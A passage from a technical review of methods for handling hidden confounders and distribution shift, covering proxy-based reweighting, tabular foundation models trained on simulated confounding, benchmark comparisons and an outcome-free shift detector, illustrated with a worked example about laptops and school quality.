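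The proxy must also have at least as many values as the confounder, and the distribution of proxy values in any one category of the confounder must not be a mixture of the distributions in the others. For example, a yes-or-no column for laboratories is not enough to separate three kinds of school. If 40% of middling schools had a laboratory, halfway between the rates for good and weak schools, a group of middling schools would look the same in that column as an equal mix of good and weak ones.

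The last condition, "weak overlap", limits how similar the categories' features may be. Each category must have some feature value that gives it a probability of at least η, where η is more than ½. The error in the inferred probabilities is then at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This ratio is zero when η is 1, and 0.29 in the laptop table, where η is 0.818.

Several solutions can fit the proxies equally well, so the method adds a penalty that favours less extreme proxy rates. In the laptop table, the penalty leads to a wrong answer. The solutions with the lowest penalty put every pupil without a laptop in a single category, although 11% of them attend good schools. Across these solutions, a laptop owner's chance of belonging to the other category can be anywhere from 64% to 100%. The proof in the appendix covers only η = 1, and even then it shows that no solution has a lower penalty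 than the correct one but doesn't rule out ties.

Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of features grows, provided that each feature adds information about the category. This is more plausible for their census tasks, which have 41 to 76 input columns, than for the childhood lead task, which has seven. However, if the features identify the category of almost every row, reweighting has little to correct, because a probability of 1 stays at 1. The method should be most useful when the features clearly identify the category for some rows but not for many others.

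The theorem also covers only the category probabilities, not the experts. A pass rate of 72.7% among laptop owners is consistent with experts that predict 80% and 40%, but also with two experts that both predict 72.7%, in which case reweighting them would not change the prediction. The proxy could rule out the identical experts. Among laptop owners in the original region, 78.8% pass at schools with a laboratory and 64.0% at schools without one. Good schools account for 96.9% of the first group and 60% of the second. The only pair of predictions that fits both pass rates is 80% and 40%. But Prashant and colleagues train the experts on features and outcomes alone, so the method relies on the network to learn specialized experts without the proxy.

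### Results on simulated and census data

The new method evidently finds a useful solution in a simulation with three hidden categories, a three-valued proxy and three features. The category frequencies change from 15%, 35% and 50% in training to 70%, 20% and 10% in the test. One feature raises the chance of a positive outcome in the first category and lowers it in the other two. ERM is right 48.4% of the time and V-REx, the best of the rival methods, 52.3%. The new method is right 89.6% of the time, or 87.0% without the penalty.

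In a second version, several training datasets with different category frequencies replace the proxy, and only one of them needs to include outcomes. The method scores 81.1%, compared with 49.0% for V-REx and 46.6% for ERM. This test may not meet the support condition. To meet it, the outcomes would have to come from the only one of the three training datasets that contains all three categories. That dataset's frequencies of 80%, 10% and 10% are close to the test data's, so ERM should have done well if it had trained on that dataset alone. Since ERM scored poorly, either it also used outcomes from the other datasets or the dataset with outcomes did not meet the condition.

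In their real-data experiments, Prashant and colleagues used five census tasks and withheld a recorded variable to serve as the hidden confounder. In the first three tasks below, one group makes up 95% of the training rows and 5% of the test rows. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Withheld variable | Proxy | ERM | Best rival | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
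| Employment | Disability | Public insurance and independent living | 67.0 | 70.2 (V-REx) | 70.9 |
| Public insurance | Age | Simulated, correct for 80% of people | 77.6 | 78.0 (IRM) | 80.9 |
| Long commute | State (California or New York) | Simulated, correct for 95% of people | 55.2 | 56.2 (IRM) | 65.8 |
| Income | State | None, three training datasets | 80.5 | 85.6 (ProxyDA) | 88.3 |
| Change of address | State | None, three training datasets | 75.5 | 75.5 (ERM) | 75.8 |

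The mixture of experts comes first in every task, even though IRM, V-REx and group DRO received the true categories during training. Two of its leads are too small to mean much. It is 0.3 points ahead of ERM on change of address, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, and 0.7 points ahead of V-REx on employment, where V-REx has a standard deviation of 1.4.

Employment is also the only task with real proxies. The simulated proxies meet the independence condition by construction, but public insurance probably does not. People without a job are more likely to qualify for it because their incomes are low, whether or not they have a disability. So there is little evidence that the method works with real proxies.

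The income result looks better than it is. The test set is 90% Puerto Rican, 5% South Dakotan and 5% Californian. If the income shares match those in Liu and colleagues' data, predicting a low income for everybody would be right about 87% of the time. The mixture of experts is only about one point better than that, and every other method is worse. Ranking gives clearer evidence of improvement. The mixture of experts gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner 84.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for ERM. The test was also easier than applying a model trained only on Californian data to Puerto Rico, because two of the three training datasets were 20% Puerto Rican.

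### What earlier methods had to observe

The reweighting formula comes from an earlier paper, *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022), which derived it for hidden groups of patients whose frequencies differ between hospitals. The paper's method needs a proxy and a "concept", a recorded variable through which the features affect the outcome. In its example, the features are measurements such as temperature and blood cultures, the concept is a doctor's summary of the infection, and the patient's region is a proxy for income. The method can adapt a trained model to a new hospital from the features alone. It doesn't require proxies in the test data or access to test data during training, although Prashant and colleagues write that it requires both. Their own method improves on it by not needing the concept.

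Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating the hidden categories at all. Their method, which appears as ProxyDA in the table above, uses a bridge function h. This assigns a score to each combination of proxy and features, chosen so that the average score equals the true outcome rate in every environment:

> P_e(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_s h(s, x) · P_e(s | x)

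In the laptop example, the scores are 1 for a pupil at a school with a laboratory and ⅓ for any other pupil. In the original region, 59.1% of laptop owners attend a school with a laboratory, so their average score is 0.591 + 0.409/3 = 0.727. In the region with few good schools, 21.5% do, and their average is 0.215 + 0.785/3 = 0.477. Both averages match the true pass rates. A researcher could find the two scores by solving two equations, one from each of two regions with known exam results, then use them in a third region without estimating how many of its schools are good.

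| Method | Needed in training | Needed at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Features, outcome, proxy, concept | Features |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Features, outcome, proxy, concept | Features, proxy, concept |
| Tsai and colleagues, with several environments | Features, outcome and proxy from each environment | Features, proxy |
| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | Features, outcome, proxy | Features |
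| Prashant and colleagues, with several environments | Features from each environment, outcome from one | Features |

ProxyDA requires both a proxy and several environments. Each of Prashant and colleagues' tasks had only one of these, so they gave ProxyDA random noise in place of the other. They also limited it to 5,000 training rows on the census tasks to save memory. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well ProxyDA works with the data it was designed for.

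### Continuous confounders and missing groups

School quality is a matter of degree, so dividing it into two categories is a simplification. Tsai and colleagues show why a continuous confounder is harder to handle. For pupils with given features, each environment gives only one average over the hidden variable. Infinitely many functions can have the same averages in all the training environments but different averages in a new one. Their guarantee with several environments therefore requires a discrete confounder, although the method still worked well in simulations with a continuous confounder and two training environments.

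*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that allows continuous confounders and cruder proxies. The method groups confounder values that have the same proxy distribution, and requires the training environments to mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. It also assumes that confounder values within a group do not differ in ways that matter for the outcome, which no one can check directly. The method uses a few outcomes from the new environment as well.

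Rahiminasab and colleagues included the mixture of experts in one of their simulations, where it did worse at all five shifts than ordinary training on a few rows from the new environment. At the strongest shift, its squared error was 0.473, compared with 0.279 for ordinary training and 0.222 for their own method. But the simulation draws the feature independently of the hidden variable, so the encoder has nothing to learn from, and the hidden variable is a missing cause rather than a confounder. The result shows that the mixture of experts fails when its assumptions are violated, but not how it compares with the other methods when those assumptions hold.

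Other successors estimate the effect of an intervention instead of making predictions. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) considers a real-valued confounder with one noisy proxy. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) keeps the confounder discrete but needs to observe only the proxy in the new environment. In the region with few good schools, 13% of all pupils attend a school with a laboratory. The bridge scores then correctly give 0.13 + 0.87/3 = 42% as the pass rate if every pupil received a laptop.

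None of these methods can handle a hidden category that never occurred in training. The closest method, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is for training data that lack one combination of outcome and background, such as waterbirds on water. The training data do show landbirds on water, so any new photographs with water backgrounds that don't fit that group must show waterbirds. This method needs a record of the background and assumes that each combination looks the same in the training and new data. A hidden confounder is not recorded, so the rows could not be sorted by it.

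### When the proxy stops tracking the confounder

All of these methods assume that the link between the confounder and whatever reveals it at deployment stays the same. For the bridge function, that link is the share of good schools and the share of weak schools that have a laboratory. Suppose the government of the region with few good schools has built laboratories in weak schools, so that 70% of them now have one, the same share as among good schools. The average bridge score becomes 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 80% both for pupils with a laptop and for those without, as if all the schools were good, but only 42% of pupils pass. For laptop owners, the adapted model predicts 80%, which is further from the true 47.7% than the original model's 72.7%.

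Real proxies can change in the same way. If a state opened public insurance to more people without disabilities, having that insurance would become a weaker sign of disability.

The building programme would not affect the mixture of experts, which uses the proxy only in training. At deployment, it infers the category frequencies from the features, so it depends on the features' link to the confounder rather than the proxy's. Laptop ownership in the charity's region is the same as in training, so the method would not change its weights, even though the correlation between laptops and passing has reversed.

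A proxy is also invalid if it is directly connected to the features or the outcome, for instance if practising in a laboratory helped pupils pass. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) points out that analysts often use several proxies to improve their estimates, but that some may violate the assumptions. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) recommends varying the assumed minimum number of valid proxies and checking whether the estimated effect stays stable.

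Two proxies can at least be checked against each other. After the building programme, the estimated share of pupils attending good schools would be 5% based on laptop ownership and 100% based on laboratories. This disagreement shows that at least one proxy's link to school quality has changed, but not which one. Exam results from a small sample of the region's pupils would show which estimate was closer.

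## Tabular foundation models trained on simulated confounding

Proxy-based methods need a recorded variable that tracks the confounder, and many real tables have none. The designer of an artificial table can create a confounder, choose which columns it affects, and then leave it out. Some developers now train general-purpose models on large numbers of such tables. This has improved predictions on ordinary test data in some comparisons, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the simulated confounders.

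### Learning from artificial tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. Each table is split into example rows with known outcomes and test rows whose outcomes the network must predict. To use the model on real data, a researcher supplies labelled example rows together with new rows, and the network predicts the new rows' outcomes without updating its weights. TabPFN and TabICL are two leading families.

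Pretraining rewards predictions that are good on average over the artificial tables. As *When to Trust a PFN* explains, the network therefore approximates

> p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the set of labelled examples and θ is a process that could have generated the table. The weight p(θ | D) depends on how well θ fits the examples and on how often the designer's generator produces such a process. The generator's distribution over processes is the prior, and a process that the prior leaves out gets no weight, whatever the examples look like.

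Standard priors draw example rows and test rows from the same process, so under them hidden confounding makes no difference to the laptop predictions. The examples from the original region fit both a process in which laptops help pupils and one in which laptops only reflect the school. Either way, 72.7% of new owners from that region should pass. The two processes lead to different predictions only if something changes between the example rows and the test rows.

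Suppose that, in a quarter of the artificial tables that look like the original region, the test rows come from the charity's region. The examples look the same in either case, so the network does best by averaging. It predicts a pass rate of 0.75 × 72.7 + 0.25 × 47.3 = 66.4% for owners and 52.2% for everyone else. Both figures are above half, so it predicts that everyone passes, which is right for 60% of pupils in either region. The rule "owners pass, the others fail" is right for 65% in the original region and 37% in the charity's. The designer chooses how often harmful shifts occur in the prior, and so how much accuracy to give up in familiar regions to reduce errors in regions where the pattern changes.

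### A shared latent variable

*Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator called O'PRIOR. It first builds a random causal model that produces the columns and the outcome, then adds flaws typical of real data, such as missing values and outliers. A final "stress" module adds confounding and makes the test rows differ from the examples.

To create a confounder, the module draws a latent value z for each row t, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the example rows. It adds this value to a random set of columns and to the outcome:

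> x_tj ← x_tj + α_x · z_t, for each chosen column j
> y_t ← y_t + α_y · z_t

The network never receives z. Each table has one confounding strength, which sets the scale of both α_x and α_y. Neither changes between example and test rows.

The shared factor in the equation doesn't by itself require the model to distinguish genuine signal from confounded association, although Bouadi and colleagues write that it does. If a column and the outcome start out independent, each with variance 1, and α_x and α_y are both 1, then adding the factor gives each a variance of 2 and gives them a covariance of 1. The best prediction of the outcome from the column then has a slope of ½ and a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 without the column. Since the same relation holds in the test rows, training rewards the network for using the confounded column. The equation also doesn't change the distribution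 of z between example and test rows, so it doesn't simulate a region where good schools are rarer.

Other parts of the stress module create the differences. The harshest builds a shortcut column from the outcome, rescaled to ŷ with mean 0 and variance 1 in the example rows:

> example rows: x = λ · ŷ + noise
> test rows: x = s · ρ · λ · ŷ + noise

The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, weakens the association, and s, which is 1 or −1, can reverse it. If λ is 1 and the noise has variance 1, a prediction fitted to the example rows has a squared error of 0.5 on those rows. When the association reverses at full strength, the error rises to 2.5, whereas ignoring the column would give 1. The reversal resembles the one in the example of the charity's laptops, but here the column is an effect of the outcome and the two share no hidden cause.

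The module can also stretch and shift chosen columns in the test rows, add a seasonal wave to the outcome, or change some columns after a break in time. Each mechanism is switched on or off separately at random. If a table combines the latent variable with a stretched column, the link between the confounder and that feature changes in the test rows.

### What the ablations can show

Bouadi and colleagues ran an ablation, which adds or removes one component to measure its effect. They pretrained a small version of TabPFN on 40,000 artificial tables per generator and kept everything else fixed. They tested it on 21 datasets from the TabArena collection and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The table gives average scores in per cent. "Ranking" is the chance that the model scores a random member of a class above a random non-member. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and weights each class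 equally. "Hybrid" causal models mix several kinds of function within one table.

| Generator | TabArena: ranking | Accuracy | F1 | OpenML: ranking | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic causal models | 78.8 | 80.9 | 55.6 | 74.1 | 66.4 | 49.3 |
| Basic, with stress module | 80.1 | 81.3 | 54.0 | 78.1 | 69.7 | 50.2 |
| Basic and hybrid | 83.2 | 83.0 | 58.8 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 59.1 |
| Basic and hybrid, with stress module | 81.9 | 82.5 | 57.3 | 80.6 | 71.7 | 52.7 |

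The stress module raises five of the six scores when the generator uses only basic causal models, but lowers all six with the richer generator. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that shift stress adds an independent gain, but their results support this only for the weaker generator, where any extra variety might have helped. The complete O'PRIOR system also scores below the basic and hybrid generator on all six measures, which Bouadi and colleagues attribute to a training schedule that uses easy tables in its early steps.

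None of the variants isolates the latent confounder. Whenever the stress module is on, shortcuts, covariate shift and drift are available too, so the confounder's own contribution could be positive, negative or zero. The separate switches would make it easy to test the confounder alone.

As Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmarks are also poorly suited to the purpose because they mostly don't test for distribution shift. A model that gives up some accuracy on familiar data to be more robust under shift would score worse on them. One of the 52 datasets contains the hospital records of diabetic patients used in TableShift's readmission task, and splitting it by admission source would have provided at least one relevant test.

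### Several environments in one table

*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial tables, half of which come from a single environment. Each of the others pools data from two to four environments derived from the same causal model. Only some of the causal model's variables become columns, so the unobserved ones can act as hidden confounders without a special step to add them.

Three of the five ways to create a new environment leave the causal model unchanged and reweight its rows:

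- Label shift samples some outcomes more often and keeps P(X | Y) fixed.
- Covariate shift favours rows near a random point in the feature space and keeps P(Y | X) fixed.
- Conditional shift favours different feature values within each outcome and keeps P(Y) fixed.

Li and colleagues set the strength of each shift to 0.1 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A shift of this size can move a 50/50 outcome to about 72/28.

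No single reweighting of this kind reproduces the region with few good schools, where P(X | Y), P(Y | X) and P(Y) all change. The weights depend on the recorded features and outcome, whereas a change in the mix of schools reweights rows by a variable the table doesn't record. The shift to that region is also larger, at 0.24 nats on the same scale.

The remaining two ways come closer, because they intervene on about 5% of the variables other than the outcome, including unobserved ones. A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value, which for school quality could mean a region with only good schools. A soft intervention redraws the function that produces a variable, which for laptop ownership could yield the charity's region. Under the paper's sampling rules, about 30% of training tables contain an intervention, but Li and colleagues don't count how many of these affect a hidden confounder.

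In TAFFY's training, every environment supplies the same share of the example rows as of the test rows, so the network is never trained to predict for a region missing from its examples. It also processes each test row separately, so it cannot detect that laptop ownership has fallen across a new region and adjust its predictions, as the mixture of experts from Prashant and colleagues can.

Li and colleagues ranked their model against four other foundation models on the classification datasets in the TALENT collection. Pooling environments improved its average rank from 2.40 to 2.17, where 1 is best, and worked better than keeping them in separate tables. The complete model had the best average rank in all 11 benchmark collections. But they kept the benchmarks' standard splits and added reweighting and interventions together, so the results show that varied tables help ordinary prediction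 but don't show that they protect against confounding.

*When to Trust a PFN* more directly tests an earlier model, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which was trained on artificial tables generated by causal models that change over time. Across 14 datasets with real or constructed shifts, the average change in out-of-distribution accuracy was −1.4 points, and on the datasets with harmful shifts it was −2.2. The waterbird photographs were among the datasets where the model did worse. These results don't rule out the general approach, since the model was built for gradual drift and half of the datasets were images or text converted into columns.

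### Results on unseen groups

The broadest recent comparison is *Beyond IID* (2026), where IID means that training and test rows are independent and identically distributed. Its benchmark, BeyondArena, uses 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates to compare three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight other methods, including XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks. The foundation models run without tuning, while the others can use 25 configurations and combine the results.

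Each dataset has a split that matches its intended use. Random splits suit predictions on new rows from the same source, and temporal splits test on later rows. Grouped splits put all rows from one group, such as a hospital or a country, in either the training set or the test set. Grouped splits are the closest to the comparisons between schools and states.

Foundation models significantly outperformed the other methods on 50% of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. They clearly lost on 42 datasets. In a regression on dataset properties, only having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split were significantly associated with a worse rank for the best foundation model. Time order had no significant effect after controlling for size, although temporal data had seemed difficult at first, and 57% of the temporal datasets exceeded 100,000 rows.

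A shifting confounder could contribute to the weakness on grouped data, but the ranks can't establish this because they compare methods on the same rows and don't show how far accuracy fell between groups. If a confounder harmed every method equally, the ranks would not change. The tuned methods also had an advantage unrelated to confounding, because tuning could select configurations by their accuracy on held-out groups within the training data.

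Data preparation also affected the grouped results. For datasets where each row has its own outcome, BeyondArena drops the column that identifies the group. When *Beyond IID* repeated the comparison without special preparation of the group column, the ranking of the methods changed considerably and TabPFN-2.6 improved. Several members of the team helped develop TabPFN or TabICL, so any bias would more likely have favoured the foundation models.

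The comparison included neither O'PRIOR nor TAFFY. Running TAFFY on the grouped datasets with and without its pooled environments would test the idea better than another set of random splits.

### What a monitor without outcomes can detect

The monitor in *When to Trust a PFN* can warn someone using a foundation model in a new region that the data there may differ from the original data, before the outcomes arrive. It briefly retrains the model's last layers to predict correctly on some labelled rows from the original environment while making predictions on a new batch that differ from the model's original ones. Doing both is easier when the new rows don't resemble the old ones, so an unusually low error on the labelled rows triggers the alarm.

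A short formula shows why no monitor can detect a change in P(Y | X) alone without outcomes. Write a(x₁, …, xₙ) for the probability that a detector raises the alarm on a batch of n independent rows. Summed over all possible batches, its chance of an alarm in environment e is

> P_e(alarm) = Σ a(x₁, …, xₙ) · P_e(x₁) · … · P_e(xₙ)

This formula does not include the outcome, so if P(X) is the same as in training, the chance of an alarm equals the false-alarm rate. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 5% of batches from the charity's region, even with larger batches or a better network.

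The monitor's detection score barely changed on nine of ten datasets when the outcome classes were reassigned, which is consistent with this argument. On the Adult census income dataset, for example, the score was 0.51 before and after (0.5 is chance), while accuracy fell by 65 points. The exception was Covertype, where the score rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the sampling procedure had slightly disturbed the features.

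A real confounder usually changes the features too, which makes it easier to notice. In a batch of 128 pupils, the size used in the monitor's main tests, about 70 would own a laptop in the original region and about 30 where good schools are rare. The difference is about seven standard deviations, so counting laptop owners would reveal it. The strict marking board would go unnoticed because it affects only the outcome.

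Features can change without making predictions worse. On hospital readmission data, the monitor raised an alarm for at least 92% of shifted batches, although accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The researchers also tried allowing an alarm only if the model's confidence had fallen. Averaged over datasets, the monitor then correctly raised no alarm on 83% of harmless batches instead of 50%, and its detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%.

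However, a model's confidence reflects only part of the accuracy lost to a confounder. For a model trained on the laptop table, average confidence and accuracy are both 65% in the original region. Where good schools are rare, its confidence falls to 59.6% and its accuracy to 56.9%. In the charity's region, its confidence is still 65%, but it is right for only 37% of pupils. Fifty exam results from there would reveal the problem, because the model would get 18 or 19 right instead of the expected 32 or 33. A researcher could then add those 50 pupils to the foundation model's example rows without retraining it.
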